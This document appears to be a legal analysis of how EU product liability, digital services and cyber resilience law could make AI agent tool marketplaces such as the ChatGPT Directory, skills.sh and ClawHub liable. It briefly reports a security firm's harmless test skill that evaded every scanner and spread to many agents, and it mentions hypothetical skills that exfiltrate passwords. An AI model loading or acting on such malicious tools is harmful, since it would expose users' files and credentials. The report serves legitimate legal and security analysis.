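# How EU product liability and digital services law could make AI tool marketplaces liable

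## AI tool marketplaces and when a tool counts as a product

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using outside software. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the use of outside software as the difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The model on its own produces text, while an agent can send an email, process a refund or change a database. It often does this through a tool, which is a third-party add-on that lets an agent perform an action.

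The two main forms of tool are MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers functions or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. It runs on the user's machine or on the developer's computers. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads and follows. Store operators also use the words "plugin" and "app", usually for one of these or a bundle of both.

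AI tool marketplaces are services where people obtain third-party tools, whether free or paid. Installing a tool usually takes a click or a single command, and the tool may then work with files, accounts and passwords that the user has opened to the agent. If the tool does damage, its developer may be a hobbyist on another continent, and the marketplace may be the only business a European court can reach. Three EU laws are relevant to marketplace operators. Few commentators have applied these laws to agent tools, so many answers depend on interpreting the legal text for cases its drafters never mentioned.

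### Three marketplaces

OpenAI's store, the ChatGPT Directory, serves ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex. It lists plugins that contain MCP servers, skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to verify their identity and pass a review before publication. The company scans skills automatically and may remove approved plugins. The developer, not OpenAI, runs the MCP server behind a listing. The guidelines set no listing fee. They allow plugins to sell only physical goods, not digital products such as subscriptions or credits, although users may sign in to a paid account they already have. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, the December 2025 announcement that opened the store to submissions, also raised the possibility that ChatGPT would recommend popular apps.

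Vercel, whose platform developers use to build and deploy websites and agents, runs skills.sh, a marketplace that is not tied to a single agent. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the site indexes every public skill distributed through an open command-line installer, shows each skill's source repository and ranks skills by anonymous install counts. Partner firms audit the skills, and Vercel removes a skill only if it fails every partner's audit. A skill that fails only some audits stays up, with the results on its page. Vercel mentions no charge and does not guarantee quality or security. Anthropic, the AI company whose open skill specification the site builds on, notes that people who are not developers wrote some of its most popular skills.

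The MCP Registry does much less. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the standard, launched it in preview as a source of self-reported entries that other marketplaces and private company registries take and adapt for their own users. According to the project's documentation, the registry holds only metadata, while the code is kept in package stores such as npm or Docker Hub. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, but the project leaves code scanning to others. Under the project's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Its *Terms of Service* place the entries in the public domain, so anyone may copy them for free.

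The labels operators use do not reliably describe what their services do. A registry, in the strict sense, only lists tools and points to where developers keep them. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* calls ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, a registry, but ClawHub also stores the skill files and serves the downloads.

ClawHub also audits what it stores, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns users that a pass does not make a release risk-free. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the security firm AIR had distributed a harmless test skill through a popular marketplace, and that every scanner the firm tried had marked it safe. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

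### Duties and liability

Public authorities enforce regulatory duties, and can investigate, order changes and fine a company even if nobody has been harmed. Civil liability allows a person who has suffered damage to claim compensation from the business responsible, without an authority having to act. The Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly impose regulatory duties. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), creates civil liability through national law, which each member state must bring into line with it.

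| Law | What it does | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Sets duties for online services that carry other people's content, including duties to check sellers | National Digital Services Coordinators; the European Commission for the largest platforms | In full since 17 February 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sets security duties for those who supply software and connected hardware | National market surveillance authorities | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
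| Product Liability Directive | Gives injured people compensation without proof of fault | Injured people, through national courts | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Because of that last date, no court has yet applied the new liability rules. A tool published before then stays under the 1985 directive, which never mentioned software. But tools change often, and under recitals 39 and 40 of the Product Liability Directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new product from the moment it is modified, even if the modification is a software update. A skill published in the summer of 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if it is substantially rewritten in 2027.

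### Software, information and services

The Directive's liability rules apply only to products. Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable item, including electricity, digital manufacturing files and software. The recitals, which are numbered explanations before the articles, guide interpretation but are not binding. Recital 13 lists computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software, and treats software as a product whether it is installed on a laptop or run in the supplier's cloud and rented out as "software-as-a-service". Information is not a product, so the recital excludes media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software".

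The easy case is a program that the user installs, such as an MCP server on a home computer, which is software and therefore a product. The exception for source code complicates this slightly, because many tools are written in languages like Python or JavaScript, where the source text is also what runs. The sensible reading is that the exception covers code as text to be read, not packages that an agent executes, since Recital 13 locates the danger of software in "its execution".

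A remotely run MCP server is harder. Recital 13 brings in software that the supplier runs, but recital 17 keeps services as such out, and nothing in the articles draws the line between the two. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes one. The Institute is an independent non-profit for legal research, its June paper binds no court, and it calls its own view tentative. It would look at whether the provider hands software to the user as a tool or uses software itself to deliver a service. To find out who is really using the software, the Institute would consider:

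- who chose this software over other means of doing the job;
- who decides when and how often it runs;
- who feeds it commands or data;
- who is first to check the output.

Its standard comparison is between driving one's own car and taking a taxi. A consumer who asks a companion chatbot for advice is like the driver, so the chatbot is a product. A patient whose hospital runs a scan through diagnostic software is like the passenger, because the hospital is providing a service, but the software is still a product for the purpose of its developer's liability.

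The Institute wrote with social media and chatbots in mind, so applying the test to agent tools extends it. Under the test, a remote MCP server that converts photographs is a product, even though the user never holds a copy of it, because the user wants the conversion, supplies the pictures and looks at the results. A server through which an agent orders a taxi is different, because the company picks the car and the driver, and the customer gets a ride.

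Agents still make the test hard to apply. An agent may choose the tool, decide when to call it and write the input, with no person checking the output before the next step. A court would then have to attribute those acts either to the person who set the goal or to the company that runs the agent. The court's answer may matter little to the tool's developer. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a manufacturer sells a self-driving car to a taxi fleet and a passenger is injured. The car is a product if the passenger sues the manufacturer, even though the ride is a service if the passenger sues the fleet. By the same reasoning, the developer has released software for somebody else's use, whether the user is the person or the company.

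A more basic worry is that remote servers may not fit the rationale for strict product liability. The European Law Institute explains this liability by the gap between a product's release and its use, which gives the manufacturer a chance to remove defects beforehand. A developer who can alter a server every hour never fully releases it. The Institute recognises this difficulty but still favours looking at who uses the software.

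### Three routes into the Directive

The European Law Institute describes three ways a provider can come within the rules. The test decides only the most direct one, in which the digital offering is itself software made available on the market. A provider whose offering is a genuine service may still be covered.

A service provider may be liable as a manufacturer for software it built for its own use. In *Veedfald*, decided in 2001, a hospital had produced a defective fluid for use on a patient at another hospital under the same municipality. The EU Court of Justice applied product liability although nobody had sold the fluid. The new Directive keeps that result by treating a person who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A taxi company that wrote its own dispatch software could thus be liable as its manufacturer. It would not be if it had bought the software from another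 firm, because in 2011 the Court did not treat a hospital as the manufacturer of a heated mattress that a third party had made. The Institute doubts whether *Veedfald* extends to software that is closely interwoven with the service around it.

The remaining route is to treat a remote service as a component of software on the user's side. Article 4(3) defines a "related service" as a digital service whose absence would stop a product from performing one of its functions, and such a service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. Many MCP tools could work this way, with a small local program that does nothing useful without the developer's remote server. If the server fails dangerously, the claimant can argue that the local program is defective. The Institute concedes that the Court may find this argument too far-fetched where the harm really came from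 the service.

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions, and it can do so only once a national court refers a case under the new rules.

### Skills made only of words

The only file that OpenClaw's *Skill format* requires in a skill is a text file, SKILL.md, so some skills have no code. ClawHub's scanner described one of them, *Openclaw Ref* (2026), as an instruction-only reference manual that installs nothing. Neither the Directive nor the Institute's paper covers such a file, so whether it is software or information is open to argument.

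The Directive's wording favours treating a tool written in plain English as information rather than software. The Directive does not define "software", an omission the European Law Institute considers deliberate, but the Cyber Resilience Act defines it as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". Paragraphs of English are not computer code in the ordinary sense. They look more like an e-book, or like the harmful newspaper advice in *Krone*, a 2021 case in which the EU Court of Justice refused to apply product liability. The Directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files also supports this reading. Such a file, for example the design from which a 3D printer makes an object, is data that drives a machine. The legislature expressly named these files to bring them within the Directive and named no other files of that sort.

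However, a newspaper reader decides whether to follow the advice, while an agent may carry out a skill's instructions without any person having read them. A careless line about deleting old backups could destroy a family's photographs just as a faulty script could. The European Law Institute reads *Krone* narrowly for a related reason. Its example is a home remedy that says to apply a horseradish poultice for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If a platform merely displays somebody's mistyped recipe, product liability does not apply. If the platform's AI writes the recipe, or wrongly selects the one bad version among several good ones, the AI's own functioning has caused the injury. This reasoning helps a claimant more against the maker of the agent than against the author of the skill, because it locates the defect in the system that processed the words.

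The component rules can avoid the dispute because a text file can be a component without being software. Article 4(4) of the Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product or inter-connects with it. However, the agent's manufacturer must have authorised or consented to the connection. Under recital 18, making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not by itself amount to consent. A store that reviews skills for its own agent comes closer to consenting than an independent index does.

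A court would probably treat a reference manual as information. It could treat a skill that directs an agent to take actions as either information or a product. Including a script removes most of this uncertainty, because the script is software, which counts as a product, and Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's instructions for use when assessing whether it is defective.

### Free tools and commercial activity

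The Directive covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a tool can be a product and still fall outside it. A free tool can still meet this condition, because Article 4(7) includes supply free of charge. Recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign, since that supply still has an economic or business character.

Software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial too. Recital 14 makes an exception where the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free remote MCP server would therefore be commercial if its developer used data from users' calendars for advertising, but not merely because the developer kept error logs solely to fix security holes.

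Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software if somebody "developed or supplied" it non-commercially. Recital 14 adds that contributing to such software, or placing it in an open repository, does not by itself put it on the market, and that supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial. (The Cyber Resilience Act has its own rules for repositories and for the organisations that support open-source projects.)

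The licence on a ClawHub skill does little to determine whether the Directive covers it. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace supports no paid skills, and every skill carries the MIT-0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Directive probably doesn't cover a skill that a volunteer publishes on those terms, but on the reasoning of recital 26, it probably does cover one that a software company gives away to bring customers to its paid service.

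The word "or" in Article 2(2) leaves it unclear whether the exclusion covers a skill that a volunteer writes and a company distributes through its commercial store. Read literally, the exclusion applies, because the development was not commercial. But recital 14 protects open repositories only if they do not supply the software commercially, and under recital 15 a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's software into its own commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, while the volunteer is not. Both recitals suggest that a business cannot rely on the volunteer's exemption, though neither mentions a store that only distributes the tool.

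## The Digital Services Act: checking sellers and keeping the exemption from liability

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives a marketplace that lists other people's tools its own duties and protections, whether or not those tools count as products. Certain marketplaces must find out who their sellers are before letting them sell. The Act's hosting exemption also protects a service from liability for what its users store on it until the service knows of illegality and fails to act. Recital 41 treats the exemption as separate from these duties, so an operator that skips its seller checks does not automatically lose it. The exemption may also matter to operators that don't have to check sellers.

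### Which marketplaces must check sellers

The Act imposes additional duties on narrower categories of service. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information public at their request. Articles 30 to 32 bind only online platforms that let consumers conclude distance contracts with traders. The final text that the Council of the European Union published defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, and a trader as any person or company acting for business purposes. A distance contract is, roughly, one that the parties conclude without meeting, for example online.

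Article 29 exempts micro and small enterprises from these duties. Under the EU's standard definition, these have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A company that outgrows the limit has 12 months before the duties start. Operators outside the EU must comply if they have many users in a member state or aim their service at one, but merely having a website that people in Europe can open is not enough.

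A store where the public can buy subscriptions to software companies' tools is plainly covered, unless it is small. The ChatGPT Directory is less clearly covered, because its plugins are allowed to sell only physical goods. If a shopper can complete an order with a merchant inside ChatGPT, OpenAI is letting consumers conclude distance contracts with traders. The argument for coverage is weaker if the plugin only sends the shopper to the merchant's own website to pay.

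A free skill marketplace may carry skills from people who publish for fun, who are not traders, and from software companies that give skills away to attract customers, which are. It is unclear whether downloading a company's free skill creates a contract. The EU definition of a distance contract does not mention a price, so whether accepting a free licence is enough would depend on national contract law. The operator will usually know which authors are traders only from their own declarations, because EU consumer law has marketplaces rely on these.

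Articles 30 to 32 do not apply to a marketplace that serves only businesses, because it has no consumers. Terms that limit use to businesses may not be enough if private users can still sign up, since the articles cover platforms that allow consumers to contract with traders.

A registry that only links also seems to fall outside. The MCP Registry makes public the entries that publishers submit, but users get the tools elsewhere and conclude no contract on the registry. The Act may not apply to such a registry at all, because recital 5 limits it to services "normally provided for remuneration".

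Vercel's skills.sh indexes public skills automatically. Under recital 14, information counts as made public only if the person who provided it directly requested its publication. If a skill's author never asked Vercel to list it, skills.sh may not be an online platform for that skill. But Vercel would then struggle to claim the hosting exemption for that skill, because the exemption also covers only information stored at a user's request.

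### Knowing who the trader is

Before a trader may offer anything to consumers in the EU, Article 30 requires the platform to obtain, where applicable:

- the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification;
- payment account details;
- the trade register and registration number;
- a signed-off commitment to offer only products and services that comply with EU law.

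The platform must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. It can consult free official databases or ask the trader for supporting documents. Recital 73 mentions trade registers, the EU's system for checking VAT numbers and certified bank statements, and rules out "excessive or costly online fact-finding exercises". A platform that has made these efforts does not guarantee to consumers that the information is reliable, and the trader is liable for its accuracy.

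If the platform later has reason to believe that a detail is wrong or out of date, it must ask the trader to correct it. If the trader does not, the platform must swiftly suspend the trader's use of its service to make offers to EU consumers until the trader complies. The trader can complain about the suspension. Article 30 gave platforms 12 months from the Act's full application to collect the details from traders already using them.

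The platform must show consumers the trader's contact details, registration and commitment, at least on the page that presents the product. It must keep all the information it collected from the trader for six months after their contract ends, then delete it. According to Recital 72, the storage period is meant to let people bring claims against the trader. Six months is short for software, which may keep running long after its developer has left the store.

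The checks that tool marketplaces publicly describe only partly match this list. OpenAI's identity check corresponds to the second item. The MCP Registry's check on publishers' names ties an entry to an account or a web domain, which doesn't by itself identify a person or company that could be served with court papers.

### Product information and illegal tools

Article 31 requires the store's listing form to have room for the information that EU law makes traders give before a sale, including safety and compliance information, the contact details of the responsible economic operator, and any required labels or markings. Before allowing an offer, the platform must make best efforts to assess whether the trader has provided this information, but it need not assess whether the information is accurate, according to Recital 74.

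After the listing goes live, the platform must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official, free and machine-readable databases identify the products on offer as illegal. This duty may currently have little effect on agent tools. Safety Gate, the EU's public alert system for dangerous products, mostly lists physical goods such as toys and chargers, and there is no obvious equivalent for skills or MCP servers.

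Under Article 32, a platform that learns by any means that a trader has offered an illegal product or service to EU consumers must inform the buyers. It must tell them that the product or service is illegal, who the trader is and how they can seek redress. The duty covers purchases in the six months before the platform found out. If the platform lacks contact details for some buyers, it must publish the same information on its site.

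Article 32 fits tools poorly. It protects people who "purchased" the product, so someone who installed a free tool may have no right to a warning. Someone who bought a tool seven months earlier would also have no right to one, even if the tool still has access to their email.

None of these articles requires a marketplace to test whether a tool is safe. An operator could keep complete records on a developer and display every required detail without inspecting the tool's code. The Cyber Resilience Act may make Articles 31 and 32 more important, because it will make many insecure tools illegal products.

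### How an operator keeps or loses the exemption

Article 6(1) protects an operator that does not know of illegal content or activity, or that quickly removes or blocks the content once it knows. In claims for damages, the operator also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent and leaves the content up. The exemption covers any type of liability for illegal content. Under recital 17 it never creates liability, so a claimant who defeats it must still find another law that makes the operator liable. Courts can order an exempt operator to take a tool down.

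Under Recital 22, knowledge has to be specific. An operator can gain it from a precise, well-supported notice or from its own investigations, but not from a general awareness that some users upload illegal material. Automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations do not prove it either. Article 8 bars any general obligation to monitor what users store. Under Article 7, an operator does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content diligently and in good faith.

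The risk for a marketplace that scans tools therefore depends on how it responds to the results. If the security firm AIR's test skill had been malicious, the marketplace's scans would not have revealed it, and the marketplace could have kept the exemption. Vercel's policy of leaving up skills that fail only some audits is riskier. An audit that only warns of broad permissions probably reveals nothing illegal. But if an audit found that a skill sends passwords to a stranger, Vercel could hardly claim it was unaware, and Article 7 would not protect it.

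An operator can also lose the exemption by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's 2011 decision in *L'Oréal v eBay*, which concerned infringing sales of the cosmetics company's products on eBay. The Court held that a marketplace does not lose protection merely by storing offers, setting terms and taking a fee, but that it is no longer neutral when it helps sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them.

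On that reasoning, a store that ranks skills by install counts probably keeps the exemption, while a store whose staff write promotional copy for a chosen tool comes close to what the Court described. The effect of reviewing listings before publication is less clear. Article 7 covers checks for illegal content and steps that the law requires, but does not mention reviews for quality or style, so a store that edits listings to suit its brand has less protection than one that screens for malware. Article 6(2) also removes the exemption where the seller acts under the operator's authority or control, and recital 23 gives the example of a platform that sets the seller's prices.

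### When the store looks like the seller

Article 6(3) limits the exemption for platforms where consumers can conclude distance contracts with traders, but only for liability under consumer protection law. Such a platform loses the exemption from that liability if it presents the item, or enables the transaction, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or someone under its control, supplies the product. Under recital 24, this applies even if the belief is wrong. The recital's examples are a platform that does not clearly display the trader's identity, one that withholds it until after the sale, and one that markets the product in its own name.

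This condition applies to small operators too, because Article 29 exempts them only from the section that contains Articles 30 to 32. The same condition determines when a platform can be liable for a defective product under the Product Liability Directive.

No court has applied the condition to agent tools. A "verified developer" badge next to the developer's name should pose little risk to the exemption, because it shows the consumer that somebody else made the tool. "Verified by" and the store's name in large letters, above the developer's name in small grey type, is riskier. Even then, a consumer may think that the store vouches for the tool without thinking that the store supplies it.

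A claimant has an easier case if a store sells an outside developer's calendar tool under the store's own name and logo. Recital 24 describes this practice, and mentioning the developer deep in the terms is unlikely to change the impression that the store provides the tool.

The condition poses the greatest risk to an operator when an agent picks the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a plumber, and the agent finds a booking tool, agrees to its terms and reports that the plumber will come on Tuesday. The user has seen only the agent's brand. The tool's listing may name the trader correctly, but only the agent has read it, and the test is what an average consumer would believe. An operator could reduce the risk by having the agent name the trader and ask for approval before it commits the user.

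The operator's best defence is that Article 6(3) assumes a transaction. If the agent calls a free converter in the background and nobody concludes a contract, the condition may not apply.

### Fines, compensation and enforcement so far

National authorities can fine an operator up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties, under penalty rules that Article 52 requires each member state to adopt. The Commission can fine the largest platforms and search engines up to the same percentage.

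Article 54 gives users a right to seek compensation for damage caused by a provider's breach of its obligations under the Act. EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers* lists this among users' new rights and notes that representative organisations can defend users after large-scale breaches. The hosting exemption does not protect the operator from such a claim, because it covers liability for what users store, not for the operator's own failures.

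If a paid tool wipes a customer's files and the store never collected the developer's address, the customer could claim compensation from the store for losing the chance to sue the developer. National law would govern the proof, and the customer would probably have to show that they could have recovered money from the developer if they had had the address. The missing address would have caused no loss if the developer had no money to pay.

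Enforcement against marketplaces has so far concerned shopping and travel. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (version of 6 November 2026) records fines of €200 million for Temu in May and €550 million for AliExpress in July, and open proceedings against Shein and Booking.com. The Commission opened the AliExpress case in 2024 partly over suspected breaches of the trader traceability rules in Article 30, but the list does not link either fine to particular articles. Apple's App Store and Google Play, the listed services most similar to a tool marketplace, have received only requests for information.

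### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being, fundamental rights and public security.

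The designation neither triggers nor rules out Articles 30 to 32, which bind platforms but not search engines. Under recital 15, each part of a mixed business follows the rules for that part, so the ChatGPT Directory could be an online platform while the search function is a search engine. The Commission had not published its full decision by early November. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The same argument could cover tools that ChatGPT calls while answering a search, but assessing their risks would not give buyers the seller's address.

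The hosting exemption depends on who provided the information, and recital 18 denies it for information that comes from the service itself. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, overstates the effect of the platform label by arguing that it would have carried the exemption and implied that a model's output is third-party material. ChatGPT's answers would still have been its own content under that label, whereas a plugin from an outside developer is already third-party content.

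*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued for a double classification six months before the designation. Its argument relies largely on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding instructions and files. Builders upload this material expecting OpenAI to keep it until deletion, which makes OpenAI a hosting service. They can also make a custom GPT public, so that any registered user can find and open it without a person approving access. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT partly an online platform. They treat ordinary prompts as hosted too, but not as public.

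Hacker and colleagues took the contrary view in 2023, arguing that generative models fall outside the hosting definition because the model, not the user, produces the text. Citing *L'Oréal v eBay*, they add that generating content is a deeper intervention than promoting a seller's offer. Lorente and Gardhouse concede the point for the model's output but not for the instructions and files that users supply. Their distinction is persuasive but difficult to apply in practice, because when a custom GPT does harm, a court may have to decide whether the builder's instructions or OpenAI's model caused it.

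The argument for treating the Directory as a platform is stronger than for custom GPTs, because outside developers submit plugins specifically for publication. The Commission's treatment of Roblox, where users publish games for other users to play, supports this argument. The definition of a platform excludes a "minor and purely ancillary feature", and OpenAI could argue that the Directory is only such a feature of ChatGPT. But the Act's example is the comments section of an online newspaper, and a store with its own submission process and review seems to be more than that.

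Even if the Directory is a platform, the hosting exemption would not cover every part of a plugin in the same way. OpenAI stores the listing and any skill files, so it can invoke the exemption for those. But users receive the output of the developer's MCP server through ChatGPT, in an answer written by OpenAI's own model.

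## The Cyber Resilience Act: security duties for those who supply tools

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), differs from the Digital Services Act in making a tool's security a condition of supplying it. Under Article 6, nobody may supply a covered product on the EU market unless it meets the security requirements in Annex I. The manufacturer has most of the duties. A marketplace operator's duties depend on its role, and some operators have none.

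### Which tools the Act covers

The Act applies only to commercially supplied "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. Almost every agent tool connects to one, so coverage usually depends on whether the tool is software, where it runs and whether somebody supplies it commercially.

Article 3(4) of the Act defines software as computer code. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as generally either machine code or source code written in a programming language. A skill made only of English instructions contains neither, so on that reading it falls outside the Act, even if an agent follows it exactly. Adding a Python script brings at least the script within the definition.

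The draft guidance covers code that a company supplies to customers commercially, even as a plain text file. But in a footnote, the Commission says that computer code is not a product under the Product Liability Directive. Taken literally, the footnote could mean that the developer of a Python tool has to meet the Act's security requirements but escapes strict liability. The footnote is weak support for that reading because the Commission also states in the draft that the guidance does not apply to other EU laws. The recital the Commission relies on is also better read as excluding source code only as text to be read.

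The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects national authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently. According to Lewis Silkin, the final text does not treat software as a product merely because people can use it remotely. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the guidance contrasts a phone app that the user installs, which is a product, with a web application.

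On that reasoning, an MCP server that runs only on its developer's computers is generally outside the Act, though the Product Liability Directive may still cover it. A remote photo converter could therefore count as a product in a user's compensation claim but not in an authority's security check.

Under Article 3(2), the Act also covers remote software if a covered product could not perform one of its functions without the remote processing, and the product's manufacturer developed the software or took responsibility for its development. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs a database its manufacturer provides. A small local program that passes requests to its developer's own server meets both conditions, so the developer must secure both the program and the server. If the program instead calls an independent company's weather service, the Act does not cover that service.

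The second condition also limits what an agent's maker is responsible for. An agent that users install is a product, but a plugin's remote server is not part of that product if an outside developer built the server independently.

Free and open-source tools are often outside the Act because their developers do not supply them commercially. Under Recital 18, whether supply is commercial depends on whether the manufacturer makes money from the software, not on who paid for its development. A company that publishes a free tool to sell other services through it may therefore be covered.

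### When a marketplace becomes a distributor

A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the EU market without affecting its properties. Charging a price is not necessary. Two recitals protect marketplaces that do less than this:

- Under recital 78, a business that only provides online intermediation for a product has none of the Act's roles for that product. If it also distributes the product, it is a distributor.
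- Under recital 20, hosting software on an open repository, package manager or collaboration platform does not by itself make it available on the market. The host is a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity.

Neither recital explains where intermediation ends and distribution begins. The difference is usually clear for physical goods, because a marketplace either sells its own stock or lists another seller's offer. But a software store may list another seller's offer and still deliver the copy from its own servers.

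Many plugins in the ChatGPT Directory rely on remote MCP servers, which are generally outside the Act. But the Directory also carries skills, which OpenAI reviews and stores as part of its business. If a skill contains a script that runs on the user's machine, an authority could argue that OpenAI supplies that script commercially. OpenAI could answer that the developer publishes the skill and that the store only connects developer and user. The Act's wording supports either argument, though OpenAI's position would be weaker if it delivered the script under its own terms.

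Vercel has a better defence for skills.sh if its installer fetches each skill from the author's repository, because Vercel then points users to software that someone else supplies. ClawHub stores and serves the files itself, so it depends more on recital 20. Its free skills and open licence make it look like an open repository, but a business that ran such a site to promote paid products could be supplying commercially. The MCP Registry has the safest position of the four because it holds only metadata and so supplies no tools. The package stores that hold the code can invoke recital 20.

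If a commercial store that carries volunteers' tools counts as a distributor, it would have to check each covered tool for a CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements. A volunteer who makes no money from a tool has no duty to provide the marking, so on a strict reading the store would have to reject the tool. The store could rely on Recital 18 to avoid this result, since under that recital providing open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. That reading fits the Act's aim of protecting open-source development, but it would be harder to defend if the store charged for the volunteer's work.

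### Importers and own-brand tools

An operator established in the EU could be an importer instead of a distributor. Article 3(16) defines an importer as a person or company established in the EU that first places on the EU market a product bearing the name of a person or company established outside it. Many tool developers are outside the EU, so a European store that supplies their tools commercially could easily qualify. Importers must confirm that the manufacturer has carried out the security assessment and prepared the technical documentation, and must add their own contact details.

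Under Article 21, a store that sells an outside developer's calendar tool under its own name takes on the manufacturer's full duties. So does a distributor or importer that substantially modifies a tool, which means changing it in a way that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Repackaging a file-reading tool so that it can also delete files would probably count, but correcting a typing error in a description would not.

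### Foundations and registries as stewards

The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that sustain open-source software without being its manufacturer. Under Article 3(14), a steward must be a legal person that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual cannot be one. Guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, *OSS and the CRA* (2025), adds that nobody becomes a steward by default and that many projects will have none.

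A foundation that maintains the Model Context Protocol's software libraries could fit the definition of a steward, because companies build such libraries into paid products. Maintaining the protocol's written specification is a weaker basis for stewardship, because the specification is not software. Running the MCP Registry is also a weaker basis, because listing other people's servers does not keep any particular server viable.

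Recital 19 nevertheless includes hosting source code or software among the forms of sustained support. The Commission's draft guidance seems narrower, because it describes a steward as the legal person that supplies the software. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen objected that this leaves out common arrangements. Nilsen's example is CPAN, an archive of software for the Perl programming language, where maintainers publish their own packages and the volunteer-run host is neither willing nor able to do more than store them. A volunteer skill registry would have the same problem if authorities treated hosting alone as stewardship.

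### What each role requires

Before supplying a product, a distributor must check that it has:

- a CE marking, which for software appears on the declaration of conformity or on the product's website;
- an identifying number or similar label, and the manufacturer's contact details;
- user instructions and the declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance;
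- a stated end date for security support.

These checks concern documents, so a distributor does not have to test the code. But Article 20 also requires it to hold back a product if information it has gives it reason to believe that the product does not comply. If the product poses a significant cybersecurity risk, the distributor must tell the manufacturer and the market surveillance authorities. Once a product is on sale, the distributor must make sure that it is corrected, withdrawn or recalled if necessary, and must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability it learns of.

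A marketplace's own scans are information in its possession. If Vercel were a distributor, it could breach Article 20 by leaving up a skill after an audit had found a serious security flaw in it. A distributor whose scanners had all passed a skill, as happened with AIR's test, would have much less reason to suspect it.

The distributor must also keep records for ten years so that it can tell authorities who supplied it with a product. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep traders' details for only six months. If the distributor learns that a manufacturer has closed and can no longer meet its obligations, it must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, the users.

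The manufacturer must build in the security that the distributor checks for. It must assess the risks, design the product accordingly and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It can usually assess its own compliance, but the Act sets stricter procedures for listed categories of security-sensitive products. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reported that no official technical standard yet gave manufacturers a presumption of compliance.

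Stewards need a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with authorities, and they have limited reporting duties. They may not put a CE marking on the software they support.

| Role | When a marketplace operator has it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It markets a tool under its own name or substantially modifies one | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
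| Importer | It is established in the EU and first places a non-EU developer's tool on the market | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher |
| Distributor | It commercially supplies other people's tools | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software steward | It is an organisation that sustains specific open-source software meant for commercial use | None |
| Online marketplace only | It connects developers and users without supplying the tool | None under this Act |

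### Reporting now, other duties from December 2027

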